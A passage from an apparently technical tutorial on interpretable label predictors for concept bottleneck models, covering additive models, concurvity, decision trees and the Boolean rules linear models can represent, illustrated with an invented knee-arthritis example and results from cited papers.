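Suppose the curve for the graded spur is 0 for grade 0, 0.1 for grade 1, 1.9 for grade 2 and 2.0 for grade 3. A clinician can see that a grade 1 spur hardly affects the prediction and that nearly all of the effect comes from the step between grades 1 and 2. They can compare this with medical knowledge, and they know to recheck X-rays that are borderline between those two grades. A logistic regression with a weight of 0.67 per grade would reach about the same total at grade 3, but it would hide the step and overstate the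 importance of a grade 1 spur.

The spur score is a probability, so a score of 0.3 means that g predicts a spur is unlikely, not that the spur is small. The threshold between 0.5 and 0.7 therefore shows how high this probability must be before it affects f's output. Because sequential training adapts f to g's errors, the curve reflects those errors as well as the relationship between spurs and the disease.

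Some bending is normal even when nothing unusual is going on. Suppose the spur is the only concept, its score q is an accurate probability, and the score carries no other information about the label. Then

P(severe | q) = q · P(severe | spur) + (1 − q) · P(severe | no spur)

This probability is a straight line in q, but the additive model draws its curves on the logit scale, where the line bends. If severe arthritis occurs in 50% of knees with a spur and 1% of knees without one, a score of 0.5 gives a probability of 25.5%, or a logit of −1.07. A straight line on the logit scale would give −2.30, halfway between the logits at the two ends. A clinician might mistake this bend for a fact about spurs.

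The formula also shows why a curve that rises and then falls is a warning sign. As q increases, the probability moves steadily from one end value to the other, so its logit also moves in only one direction. With several concepts, the argument needs further assumptions, notably that a spur always pushes the prediction in the same direction. But if a spur score of 0.6 raises f's prediction of severe arthritis more than a score of 0.95 does, the curve probably needs checking. The scores from g may not be accurate probabilities or may contain leakage, there may be too few patients in that range, or another concept's curve may be compensating.

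### Ways to fit the curves

Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani introduced generalised additive models in 1986, using splines, which are smooth curves made of short polynomial pieces. Their fitting procedure, backfitting, cycles through the concepts repeatedly, fitting each concept's curve to what the other curves leave unexplained. Splines are easy to read, but they can smooth over sudden jumps. Some versions continue in a straight line beyond the training data, which can cause large errors with logits because they have no upper or lower limit.

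Explainable boosting machines use decision trees instead. Each small tree uses a single concept to correct some of the remaining error, and the trees for each concept add up to its curve. The curve moves in steps, which suits thresholds. The usual software can also select pairwise terms automatically, but not for labels with more than two categories, such as bird species.

Neural additive models, introduced in 2021, give each concept its own small neural network with one input and one output. All the networks are trained together by gradient descent, which provides the gradients needed for joint training with g. The drawback is size, since each concept's network typically has about 6,400 parameters.

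Radenovic, Dubey and Mahajan (2022), in *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability*, reduced this by sharing. One network produces a common set of curves h₁ to h_B, usually 100 of them, and each concept mixes them in its own proportions:

fⱼ(cⱼ) = Σᵣ aⱼᵣ hᵣ(cⱼ)

Each new concept then adds about 100 parameters instead of a whole network. For a task with several labels, the model uses one curve per concept and multiplies it by a separate weight for each label. The weight can stretch or flip the curve for a particular label but cannot otherwise change its shape. With 278 concepts and 200 species as labels, the model has 278 curves and 55,600 weights, so it is harder to check than a linear layer for the same concepts and species.

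*CAT* (Duong, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses a polynomial, in the manner of a Taylor expansion. Its second-order model is a weighted sum of the concepts, their squares and the product of each pair. (The square of a yes-or-no concept equals the concept itself, so it adds nothing.) For predicting the price of Airbnb listings from six concepts, the polynomial has 27 terms and a constant, which fit on a few lines. But the meaning of its concepts is less certain than in an ordinary concept bottleneck model. Users only sort the input features into groups such as "location" and "reviews", and a network compresses each group into one number, without any annotations to fix what a high value means. A reader therefore can't tell from the positive weight on "location" whether the model predicts higher prices for better locations.

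### Experiments on predicted concepts

Radenovic and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. They trained detectors for 278 bird features, such as orange legs or striped wings, using the part annotations in CUB. They applied these detectors to CUB and to iNaturalist Birds, a harder collection with 1,486 species, and fitted several label predictors to the resulting scores. They also used Common Objects, a private object-detection dataset with 2,618 part and attribute scores.

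| Label predictor | CUB, accuracy | iNaturalist Birds, accuracy | Common Objects, mean average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 74.5% | 39.3% | 19.2% |
| Neural additive model | 76.3% | 41.9% | 20.6% |
| Neural basis model | 76.8% | 42.3% | 21.7% |
| Neural additive model with pairs | 77.1% | 45.9% | – |
| Neural basis model with pairs | 77.7% | 46.8% | 23.8% |
| XGBoost (opaque tree ensemble) | 71.9% | – | – |
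| Multi-layer network (opaque) | 76.8% | 45.8% | 23.8% |

Replacing weights with the curves of the neural basis model gained between 2.3 and 3.0 percentage points. On CUB, this was enough to match the opaque network. On the other two datasets, the model needed pairwise terms as well as single-concept curves to match it. Pairwise terms make the model much harder to read, since 278 concepts form 38,503 pairs. On CUB, adding them gained less than one further percentage point.

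These gains don't contradict the result for yes-or-no concepts, because f received graded detector scores rather than zeros and ones. Nor do they show that the curves captured something true about birds, because a curve can also gain accuracy by correcting the detectors' scale or by using leaked information. A comparison on hard values would help separate these explanations, but the paper doesn't report one. The iNaturalist photographs also lack the part annotations that the detectors learned from, so the meaning of the detectors' scores on those photographs is unchecked. The results for all three image datasets may be somewhat optimistic, because they come from validation data that the researchers also used to choose settings.

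The gap between linear and additive models was larger in an experiment with only five concepts per task. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model*, had GPT-5 propose the concepts and used CLIP to label the images with them. They then compared several label predictors under sequential training. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, the same ranking measure as for the skin lesion models. A score of 0.5 is chance level.

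| Label predictor | Faces: male or female | Cat or dog |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.893 | 0.711 |
| Neural additive model with pairs | 0.922 | 0.851 |
| Their model, with larger groups of concepts | 0.936 | 0.878 |

The paper doesn't report an additive model without pairwise terms, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the curves. The five concepts are also a poor basis for an explanation, whichever f is used, because a linear model can barely tell cats from dogs with them.

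The evidence from the experiments above is thin. Additive label predictors are rare, and *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) lists neural additive models among the few exceptions to linear predictors. The researchers who ran the experiments were demonstrating their own additive models, and concept bottlenecks were one application among several. None of the experiments used findings that experts had graded on a scale, such as the severity of a spur, although curves should be most informative for findings of this kind.

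### Curves that offset each other

Correlated concepts make the weights of a logistic regression ambiguous. Curves make this problem worse because there are more ways for them to compensate for each other. The general name for it is concurvity. Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, define perfect concurvity as the existence of curves hⱼ and a constant h₀, not all zero, such that

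h₀ + Σ hⱼ(cⱼ) = 0

for every case in the data. Anyone can then add these curves, in any amount, to the curves of a fitted model without changing a single prediction on those data.

If the scores for narrowing and sclerosis are always equal, a logistic regression can only move weight from one to the other. An additive model can also put a dip in the narrowing curve and a matching bump in the sclerosis curve. These cancel out in the prediction, but a doctor could mistake both for real effects.

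Correlations between the concept scores don't always reveal the problem. In one simulation, Siems and colleagues drew the first input from a bell curve centred on zero, and used its absolute value as both the second input and the label. The two inputs are uncorrelated, but a V-shaped function of the first reproduces the second exactly. A neural additive model spread the effect over both inputs, and their contributions had a correlation of 0.92.

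The proposed remedy adds a penalty to the loss, equal to λ times the average absolute correlation between pairs of contributions. In the simulation, it reduced the correlation to −0.03 with little loss of accuracy. A very large λ reduces accuracy, so users have to train models with several values of λ and compare them. When two inputs are identical, the penalty makes the model use only one of them, selected arbitrarily. This makes the curves easier to read, but the model may omit the concept that matters.

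Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, show how hard this choice can be. They simulated seven variables, three of which directly affected the label. A model given those three had an average error of 0.528. Swapping one for a variable with only an indirect effect raised the error to 0.539, a small difference given the variation between runs. They also found that contributions could still be related in more complicated ways after the penalty had reduced their correlation. They suggest giving experts a set of equally good models instead of one, which multiplies the number of curves to read.

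Curves over predicted concepts can also slope in the wrong direction. In *Tensor Product Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model*, Park, Kong and colleagues (2025) predicted whether the person in a CelebA celebrity photograph was male, using the other annotated attributes as concepts. In the fitted curves, higher scores for "no beard" and "wearing lipstick" made "male" more likely, when they should make it less likely. The paper doesn't explain why, but related attributes, such as moustaches and heavy make-up, may have compensated for the two curves.

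When the researchers required the two curves to fall, accuracy stayed about the same. Such a monotone constraint sacrifices little accuracy if somebody knows the right direction in advance. However, because the constraint forces the curves to look sensible, readers can no longer use their shape to detect faulty concept scores.

### Curves that change between runs

Neural additive models trained on the same data can produce different curves if their random starting values differ. Radenovic and colleagues trained 100 neural additive models and 100 neural basis models to predict Californian house prices. The average standard deviation of the curves across runs was 0.99 for the neural additive models and 0.20 for the neural basis models. The curves diverged most where there were few data points.

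For soft concepts, those sparse regions are likely to be in the middle of the scale, because a confident g gives most cases a score near 0 or 1. The middle is also where a curve can differ most from a straight line, so the threshold in the invented spur curve might depend on a handful of patients. Overlaying the curves from many runs, with shading for the number of cases in each range, reveals such weak spots, but it requires training the model many times.

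Park, Kong and colleagues instead built the curves from adjustable S-shaped steps that each average zero over the data. When they resampled the house-price data ten times, their curves varied less than those of neural additive models or neural basis models (0.012 on their instability measure, against 0.045 and 0.039 respectively). Prediction errors were similar.

Part of the variation is harmless, because the heights of the curves are arbitrary. For example, adding 1 to the narrowing curve and subtracting 1 from the spur curve changes no prediction. The usual solution is to shift each curve so that its average over the training data is zero, and adjust the intercept to match. This doesn't change the predictions, but each contribution is then measured relative to the average patient rather than a patient without the finding.

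### What pairwise terms do to the single curves

Once a model includes pairwise terms, the curve for one concept no longer gives its whole effect. It may not even show the right direction. Write n for narrowing and s for spur, and suppose the logit is n + s + ns. Park, Kong and colleagues use an equation of this form to show that the same function has more than one decomposition:

n + s + ns = −n + s + n(s + 2)

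The single term for narrowing counts towards severe arthritis on the left and against it on the right, where the pairwise term makes up the difference. Both sides give the same prediction for every patient.

The standard remedy is the sum-to-zero condition, which requires each pairwise term to average zero over either concept while the other stays fixed. This moves any effect of a single concept into that concept's own curve. The decomposition is then unique, but each curve shows an effect averaged over the values of the other concepts. In the example, narrowing adds 1 to the logit without a spur and 2 with one. If half the patients have spurs, the curve for narrowing rises by 1.5, and if a tenth have them, it rises by 1.1. Two hospitals with different proportions of spurs could therefore get different curves for the same underlying rule.

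The number of pairs also grows quickly, from 3 for three concepts to 45 for the ten knee concepts and 6,216 for the 112 bird attributes. In *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (Kishimoto, Yamanishi and colleagues, 2026), neural additive and basis models with all pairs ran out of memory in tests with more than 100 inputs. The paper's method fixes the number of curves and surfaces in advance, for example at 50 of each, and learns during training which inputs to use. This solves the memory problem, but 50 heat maps are still a lot to read. When concepts are strongly dependent, another selection of inputs might also predict the label just as well.

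## How does a decision tree turn concepts into a label?

A decision tree compares one concept's value with a threshold, uses the result to choose the next concept to test, and continues until it reaches a label. Logistic regression and additive models instead add up a contribution from every concept. A doctor can follow the tests that led to a tree's prediction without doing any arithmetic.

### Following one path

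The first test in a tree is the root, the end points are leaves, and the tests from the root to a leaf form a path. The depth of a tree is the number of tests on its longest path. The invented tree for the knee example has a depth of two and three leaves. Each leaf predicts the more common outcome among the training knees that reach it.

| Path | Severe among training knees | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
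| Narrowing below 0.5 | 8% | Not severe |
| Narrowing at least 0.5, spur at least 0.5 | 95% | Severe |
| Narrowing at least 0.5, spur below 0.5 | 40% | Not severe |

The patient in the example has a narrowing score of 0.9 and a spur score of 0.3, so the tree predicts "not severe". The tree doesn't test calcification. The invented logistic regression gave this patient a 71% probability of severe arthritis, and the additive model gave 60%. The tree's label doesn't show how uncertain the prediction is. Four in ten training knees in that leaf were severe, so an explanation should include the leaf's percentage as well as its path.

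### Growing a tree one split at a time

Programs usually build a tree from the top down. At each node, they try every concept and every useful threshold, and keep the test that best separates the labels. Then they repeat the search within each of the two resulting groups. This method is greedy because it takes the best immediate split and never revisits it.

A common measure of how mixed a group is, is its entropy. If a proportion p of the group is severe,

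H = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p)

Entropy is 0 when all the labels are the same and 1 when they are evenly split. The information gain of a test is the entropy of the group before the split minus the average entropy of the two groups after it, weighted by their sizes:

Gain = H(all) − [(n₁/n) H(group 1) + (n₂/n) H(group 2)]

Suppose the training data contain 200 knees, 70 of them severe. The entropy at the root is 0.934. Splitting on narrowing gives 100 knees with the finding, 62 of them severe, and 100 without it, 8 of them severe. The entropies of these two groups are 0.958 and 0.402, which average 0.680, so the gain is 0.934 − 0.680 = 0.254. The other two findings separate the knees less well.

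| Finding tested at the root | Knees with it | Severe with it | Severe without it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowing | 100 | 62% | 8% | 0.25 |
| Spur | 60 | 70% | 20% | 0.16 |
| Calcification | 80 | 45% | 28% | 0.02 |

The tree therefore tests for narrowing at the root. Among the 100 knees with narrowing, testing for a spur gains another 0.26 bits. This test splits them into a group of 40, of which 38 are severe, and a group of 60, of which 24 are severe.

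Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026) explain in *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* that entropy is a sensible splitting criterion because it equals the lowest average cross-entropy loss a group can have if every member receives the same predicted probability. A greedy tree that splits on entropy therefore reduces the same loss as logistic regression, but one split at a time.

If the tree is fitted to true concept annotations of 0 and 1, every threshold between those values produces the same split, and 0.5 is just the usual choice. In sequential training, the tree is fitted to soft scores, so the choice of threshold can change the split. If a concept has 200 distinct scores, there are 199 possible splits, and the threshold with the highest gain may be 0.42 or 0.58.

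### Stopping and pruning

Without limits, a program can keep splitting until nearly every leaf contains a single label. Such a tree fits chance patterns in the training data. To reduce this, one can limit the depth or, as Ragkousis and Parbhoo do, require a minimum number of training cases in each leaf. The minimum also makes the percentages in the leaves more reliable, since a figure of "95% severe" is better supported by 40 knees than by a handful.

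Pruning removes splits after the tree has grown. Cost-complexity pruning looks for the version of the tree with the lowest value of

error rate + γ × number of leaves

where γ is the price of a leaf. Suppose the program grew the invented tree to a depth of two on both sides. Among the 100 knees without narrowing, testing for a spur would give one leaf with 20% severe cases and one with 5%. This has a small information gain, but both leaves predict "not severe". With γ = 0.01, the value Schwartz and colleagues used in their main comparison, pruning removes the split.

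| Version of the tree | Leaves | Training error | Error + 0.01 × leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not severe" for everyone | 1 | 35% | 0.36 |
| Narrowing only | 2 | 23% | 0.25 |
| Narrowing, then spur if there is narrowing | 3 | 17% | 0.20 |
| Narrowing, then spur on both sides | 4 | 17% | 0.21 |

The pruned tree is easier to read and predicts the same labels, but it no longer distinguishes patients with a 20% risk from those with a 5% risk. Someone who also needs risk estimates might prefer to keep the split.

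### Why the best tree is hard to find

Greedy growth can miss a good tree if a concept is useful only in combination with another. Suppose a label applies when exactly one of two findings is present, and all four combinations are equally common. Splitting on either finding alone leaves the labels evenly mixed, so the information gain is zero. A tree of depth two would classify every case correctly, but information gain provides no basis for making the first split.

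An optimal tree has the lowest error of all possible trees, or the lowest value of a score such as error plus γ per leaf. Finding one is hard because there are so many candidates. With the 112 yes-or-no concepts of the CUB bird data, there are about 2 × 10¹⁴ ways to choose the seven tests of a full tree of depth three, and about 4 × 10³⁰ ways to choose the 15 tests at depth four. Search programs can rule out large families of trees without examining each one. But Hyafil and Rivest proved in 1976 that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method has a manageable running time on every large instance.

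Schwartz and colleagues compared greedy growth with a program that searches for optimal trees. On 20 datasets with yes-or-no features, the search ran out of memory on the two largest. It clearly outperformed greedy growth on three artificial problems in which single features predict the label poorly. On the other 15 datasets, it averaged 85.4 on their summary measure of accuracy, and greedy growth averaged about 84.8. Their trees could pass difficult cases to a black box, which may have narrowed the gap. Still, the result suggests that greedy trees are usually adequate unless the label depends on combinations of concepts that are uninformative on their own.

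### A rule instead of a sum

The invented patient's path through the tree gives the rule "if narrowing is at least 0.5 and the spur score is below 0.5, predict not severe". Schwartz and colleagues call such an explanation sufficient, because every case that satisfies the rule gets the same prediction. The doctor doesn't need the patient's other findings and can apply the rule to the next patient without running the model.

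A tree automatically provides a sufficient rule for every prediction. The largest terms in a weighted sum may not be sufficient. In the invented logistic regression, the intercept and the narrowing term add up to −0.3. The spur and calcification terms could leave the total there or raise it to as much as 2.7, so narrowing alone does not determine the prediction. Adding the spur term brings the total to 0.3, and calcification can only increase it, so narrowing and the spur are sufficient together. Showing this requires working out how much the calcification term could change the total, which doesn't work when the inputs are logits because that term then has no limits.

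The difference matters most when there are many concepts. A path in a tree of depth eight has at most eight tests, no matter how many concepts the rest of the tree uses, while the dense CUB layer has 112 terms for each species.

### Tests that were not needed

A sufficient rule may still be longer than necessary. In the invented tree, the patient's path tests narrowing and then the spur. But a spur score below 0.5 leads to "not severe" whether or not there is narrowing, so the spur test is enough on its own. A doctor who reads the whole path might wrongly conclude that narrowing counts in favour of "not severe".

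Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, study this problem. A path explanation contains redundancy if some of its tests can be dropped and the remaining tests still guarantee the same label. One way to find a shorter rule is as follows:

1. List the paths that lead to a different label.
2. Drop one concept's tests from the path being explained.
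3. Check whether the remaining tests still contradict at least one test on every path in the list. If they do, leave the concept out, and otherwise put it back.
4. Repeat for each of the other concepts.

The tree labels a knee "severe" only if it has both narrowing and a spur. The invented patient has narrowing but a spur score below 0.5. That score alone rules out "severe", so the rule explaining the label can leave out narrowing. However, the shorter rule does not determine the risk. Among training cases with a spur score below 0.5, 40% of knees with narrowing were severe, compared with 5% of those without it. A doctor who wants to know the risk therefore still needs the full path.

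Redundant tests also appear in published trees. One tree for predicting reoffending tests people's prior offences, age and juvenile record. For someone aged 25 or under with two or three prior offences, the path includes the juvenile record even though it makes no difference to the prediction. In a tree for noughts and crosses, produced by a program that searches for optimal trees, one path tests the centre square and two corners, although the corners alone determine the prediction. Izza and colleagues prove that even trees of the smallest possible size can have paths far longer than needed to explain the prediction.

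They conclude that trees shouldn't count as interpretable if the term means having succinct explanations. This seems too strong a verdict on using trees, because they also provide algorithms that remove the redundancy in negligible time. The redundancy is still a good reason not to present the raw path as the shortest explanation for a prediction.

### What a threshold discards

A threshold reduces a concept score to one of two outcomes. In the invented tree, a narrowing score of 0.51 has the same effect as 0.99. But a small change that crosses the threshold can have a large effect. If the patient's spur score rose from 0.49 to 0.51, the estimated risk would jump from 40% to 95%. In the logistic regression, the same change would add only 0.04 to the logit.

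*ConceptTree* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a decision tree to choose a robot arm's next action. In one example, the robot had already put bread into a microwave, but the score for "bread inside microwave" was 0.555, just below the tree's threshold of 0.578. The tree therefore selected "open the microwave" instead of "close the microwave". A cutoff of 0.5 would have given the right branch here. Readers need to see each score next to its threshold, because the words "bread not inside microwave" don't show how close the decision was.

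An error at one test is hard to recover from further down the tree, because a wrong turn excludes every leaf on the other side. In a weighted sum, by contrast, correct evidence from other concepts can outweigh one wrong value. Suppose a path has eight tests, and each goes the right way 95% of the time, independently of the others. All eight then go the right way only about 66% of the time. If each label has just one leaf, the remaining 34% of cases get the wrong label.

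### Many labels need many leaves

Each leaf predicts one label, and a tree of depth d with yes-or-no tests has at most 2^d leaves. Seven levels allow 128 leaves and eight allow 256, so a tree needs a depth of at least eight to predict all 200 CUB species. Schwartz and colleagues chose a depth of eight for their bird tree, which can also defer to a black-box model.

A tree with 200 leaves contains 199 tests, whatever its shape, while a linear layer with five weights per species has 1,000 weights. The tree resembles the identification keys in field guides, and each path is short enough to read. It is harder to see how the tree uses a single concept, because "black wing" may be tested in dozens of places, each reached only by birds with particular results on the earlier tests, whereas a linear layer has all its weights for "black wing" in one column.

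A tree of the minimum depth may still not have a leaf for every species, because a greedy algorithm may use several leaves for one species and none for another. Two species will also share a leaf at any depth if the annotated concepts don't distinguish them.

### Small changes in the data can change the tree

A greedy program chooses one concept at each node, so when two concepts nearly tie, a few training cases can decide which one it chooses. Suppose we add sclerosis to the invented data, and it matches narrowing in 198 of the 200 knees. Of the other two, one severe knee has narrowing without sclerosis, and one knee that is not severe has sclerosis without narrowing. Narrowing still has the higher information gain, at 0.25 against 0.23. If the hospital then adds two severe knees with sclerosis but no narrowing, the gain becomes 0.232 for narrowing and 0.239 for sclerosis, so sclerosis becomes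 the root.

Most patients would still get the same prediction, but their explanations would now include a different finding. The change can also alter later tests, because the program chooses each one using only the cases that reach that node. A logistic regression fitted to correlated concepts has a similar ambiguity, but with a suitable penalty its weights shift gradually, whereas the tree replaces one concept with another.

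Ragkousis and Parbhoo note that trees fitted separately to hard and soft versions of the same concepts can contain very different splits, which makes the trees difficult to compare. Their tree-based method for exposing leakage therefore keeps the tree for hard concepts fixed and only extends its leaves.

Refitting the tree on several random samples of the training data can show whether the root split is stable. If the root splits on narrowing in some trees and sclerosis in others, a reader shouldn't treat either as the model's main medical finding. Averaging many trees makes predictions more stable, but a reader can no longer follow a single path to the label.

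### Soft trees, in which every leaf contributes

A soft tree replaces each yes-or-no test with a probability of going each way. Every case reaches every leaf to some degree, and the prediction is an average over the leaves:

P(severe) = Σ P(reaching the leaf) × P(severe in the leaf)

We can turn the invented tree into a simple soft tree by using the concept scores as the branch probabilities. The patient takes the "narrowing" branch with probability 0.9, and then the "spur" branch with probability 0.3.

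| Leaf | Probability of reaching it | Severe in the leaf | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| No narrowing | 0.10 | 8% | 0.008 |
| Narrowing and spur | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 | 95% | 0.257 |
| Narrowing, no spur | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 | 40% | 0.252 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.517 |

The risk is now 52%, so the prediction changes from "not severe" to "severe", even though the patient and the leaves are the same. It changes because the soft tree includes the 30% chance of a spur, which the ordinary tree left out. The soft tree's output also changes smoothly with the scores, which makes joint training possible.

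The drawback is that the explanation is once again a sum, so no single path is sufficient. In this example, the most likely leaf predicts "not severe" while the whole tree predicts "severe". Learned soft trees can be even harder to read, because each node often combines many concepts. In *Concept Flow Models*, Wang and Paschke (2026) describe a soft tree that Rodríguez, Cuéllar and Morales used in 2024 as the label predictor of a concept bottleneck model. Every node received every concept. If each node is a logistic regression, a soft tree of depth three over 112 concepts has seven nodes and 784 weights, not counting the intercepts and leaves.

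### Neural-backed trees, whose nodes may have no name

Some models contain a tree but no concept bottleneck. Wan, Dunlap and colleagues (2020), in *Making decision trees accurate again*, presented neural-backed decision trees, which build a hierarchy of labels from a trained network. The network's last layer has one row of weights per label. The method repeatedly merges the labels with the most similar rows, and the order of merging gives the tree. They then train the network further, adding a loss that rewards the correct branch at each node. To classify an image, the model compares the network's features with a vector for each branch.

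For a photograph of a dog, the path might be "animal, chordate, carnivore, dog". The researchers infer these names afterwards, and the tree does not use them as tests. They look up what the labels below a node have in common in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns in a hierarchy. They could name every node for CIFAR-10, which has ten labels, but only some of the nodes for ImageNet, which has 1,000. To check the names, they used images of things that were not in the network's training data, such as elephants, which should go to the branch called "animal".

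At the time, ordinary decision trees trailed neural networks by up to 40 percentage points on image classification. The neural-backed tree came within one point of the network on three small-image datasets and reached 75.3% on ImageNet, about 14 points above the best competing tree method. It avoided most of the usual accuracy loss because its nodes used all the network's features. Those features have no names, so a reader can see that the model placed an image among the animals, but not which visible properties led it there. The hierarchy can also group classes strangely. One built from a weaker network put frogs, cats and aeroplanes together.

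### Giving each node its own concepts

Wang and Paschke combine a tree of labels with named concepts. Their Concept Flow Model differs from a neural-backed tree in that every branch decision passes through a small set of concepts chosen for that node. They build it in four steps:

1. Average CLIP's image features for each label and merge similar labels into a tree. Remove nodes that separate their branches poorly.
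2. Use a language model to name the remaining nodes and to propose visible concepts for each label.
3. At each node, fit a sparse logistic regression to the concept scores and keep the concepts with the largest weights.
4. Train the weights at all nodes together. Each node converts its weighted concept scores into branch probabilities, and the model multiplies the probabilities along the path to each label, along with a learned correction for that label.

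In one example, the model classifies a cat by first separating animals from vehicles, using concepts such as "facial markings" and "fur texture". It then narrows the choice to domesticated animals and finally uses "sensory whiskers" to help separate cats from dogs and horses. A flat model, which has one linear layer over all the concepts, also uses "vehicle body paint" and "side doors" to classify the same cat.

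The model gives every label some probability, as a soft tree does, but each label has only one path, which makes labels easier to compare. The paths to cat and dog share their first nodes, and the probabilities at those nodes cancel when we divide one label's probability by the other's. The comparison depends only on the nodes from where the paths split onward and on the two learned corrections.

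The tree and the flat models used the same total number of concepts in the experiments. The flat model in the table is LaBo, an earlier method that also gets its concepts from a language model. In the last column, random phrases replace the meaningful concepts.

| Dataset | Model | Effective concepts (NEC) | Accuracy | Accuracy with random phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Concept Flow | 7 | 91.6% | 76.5% |
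| CIFAR-10 | Flat | 58 | 90.9% | 89.2% |
| CUB | Concept Flow | 109 | 65.7% | 47.1% |
| CUB | Flat | 358 | 65.1% | 52.2% |
| TinyImageNet | Concept Flow | 92 | 70.8% | 64.9% |
| TinyImageNet | Flat | 369 | 69.9% | 68.8% |

The tree matched the flat model's accuracy using between an eighth and a third as many effective concepts. However, the flat models had no sparsity penalty, so a linear layer can give shorter explanations than theirs. Also, 109 concepts per bird species is still far too many to read.

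Random phrases helped the tree less than the flat model, especially on CIFAR-10, but this advantage comes from giving each node fewer phrases. When Wang and Paschke gave each node as many random phrases as the entire flat model had, the tree's accuracy rose to about the flat model's level. Adding nodes without adding concepts would leave fewer concepts for each node, but deeper trees were less accurate when the total number of concepts stayed the same.

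The trees in these experiments had only four internal nodes. With 200 bird species, the average node has about 50 branches, which makes it more like a large logistic regression than a yes-or-no test. The hierarchy explains little of the accuracy on CIFAR-10, the easiest task. Grouping the labels at random gave 90.8%, compared with 92.3% for the CLIP hierarchy, so high accuracy doesn't show that a grouping is meaningful. The concepts on a path can also be wrong. One explanation for a belted kingfisher included "orange streaks" that were not in the photograph.

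### Choosing a robot's next action

Wen and colleagues use an ordinary single-path tree. Their robot arm carries out four household tasks, and at each step the model uses a camera image to select an action such as "open the fridge". Each task has between 11 and 21 concepts, such as "cup contains liquid". The language model GPT-5.1 labelled training images with these concepts, and a small concept predictor was trained to reproduce the labels. A greedy algorithm then grew a tree on the predicted scores, using entropy to choose the splits, with a maximum depth of seven.

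Some steps look alike, so the tree can also receive the concept scores from the previous step. For comparison, the researchers fitted a sparse linear layer to the same scores. The table shows how much of each task the model completed before its first wrong choice, as a mean and standard deviation over five training runs.

| Task | Decision tree | Sparse linear layer |
|---|---|---|
| Putting away fruit and snacks | 94.9% ± 6.2 | 100.0% ± 0.0 |
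| Heating bread | 84.6% ± 4.6 | 79.7% ± 3.9 |
| Preparing a cola | 95.1% ± 4.5 | 87.3% ± 2.2 |
| Brewing coffee | 37.1% ± 17.4 | 18.2% ± 6.1 |

The tree did better on the three harder tasks, which fits the idea that the right action depends on combinations of conditions. But the evidence is modest, since there were only five runs and the tree's advantage on the bread task was small. On the coffee task, the tree's results varied nearly three times as much between runs as the linear layer's. Part of this variation comes from retraining the concept predictor, but the linear layer used the same concept scores.

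The tree's explanations were much shorter than the linear layer's. A path averaged 3.2 tests on the fruit task and 5.8 on the coffee task, while the linear layer had about 15 to 19 nonzero weights per action. The complete tree had eight tests for fruit and about 55 for coffee. An operator can therefore easily check why the robot chose one action while making coffee, but checking the whole policy takes much longer.

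Better results on the coffee task required a less readable model. The concept predictor's training loss included a term that rewarded scores useful for choosing the action. With a larger weight on this term and a maximum depth of ten, the tree completed 80% of the coffee task, but its paths were longer. Wen and colleagues also warn that too much weight on this term can distort what the concept scores mean. On the cola task, the largest weight they tried reduced completion to 75%.

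## Which concept-to-label rules can each model represent?

The robot's decision tree beat the sparse linear layer on tasks where the right action probably depends on combinations of conditions. For yes-or-no concepts, we can work out exactly which combinations a sum can express.

Suppose the concepts are hard, g predicts them perfectly, and they determine the label. The label is then a Boolean function of the concepts, which assigns 0 or 1 to every combination of concept values. Three concepts have eight combinations, and each combination can have either label, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. A model can represent a rule if some choice of its weights, curves or splits gives the right label for every combination, even if training doesn't find that choice.

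### Rules that count findings

Here are four rules for the invented knee findings.

| Narrowing | Spur | Calcification | Number present | Any (OR) | At least two | All (AND) | Odd number (parity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
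| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Logistic regression predicts the label when the logit is positive. For OR, "at least two" and AND, it can give every finding a weight of 1 and change only the intercept. An intercept of −0.5 makes the logit positive as soon as one finding is present, −1.5 requires two findings and −2.5 requires all three. For "at least m of k", the formula is

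logit = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₖ − (m − ½)

A linear threshold rule is one that some weighted sum with a cutoff can represent. The weights can differ, and some can be negative. For example, let n be 1 if there is narrowing and s be 1 if there is a spur, with each 0 otherwise. Then n − s − 0.5 is positive only for narrowing without a spur.

A weighted sum cannot represent parity, where the label is on only when the number of findings present is odd. As findings are added, the label switches on, off and on again, while a sum with equal positive weights only rises. Unequal weights also fail, even with just two findings.

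### Four inequalities that rule out XOR

The parity of two findings is XOR, which is true when exactly one finding is present. To represent it, a logistic regression with intercept b and weights w₁ and w₂ would have to satisfy all four conditions below.

| Narrowing | Spur | XOR | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | b ≤ 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | b + w₁ > 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | b + w₂ > 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | b + w₁ + w₂ ≤ 0 |

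Adding the second and third conditions gives 2b + w₁ + w₂ > 0, but adding the first and fourth gives 2b + w₁ + w₂ ≤ 0. These contradict each other, so no weights satisfy all four conditions. An additive model on yes-or-no concepts is equivalent to a logistic regression, so no curves work either.

In a linear rule, each finding always counts either for the label or against it. XOR of spur and narrowing is not linear, because a spur makes the label apply when there is no narrowing and stops it from applying when there is. The rule "if there is narrowing, go by the spur, and otherwise go by calcification" is not linear either, because adding narrowing makes the label apply to a patient who has only a spur and stops it from applying to a patient who has only calcification.

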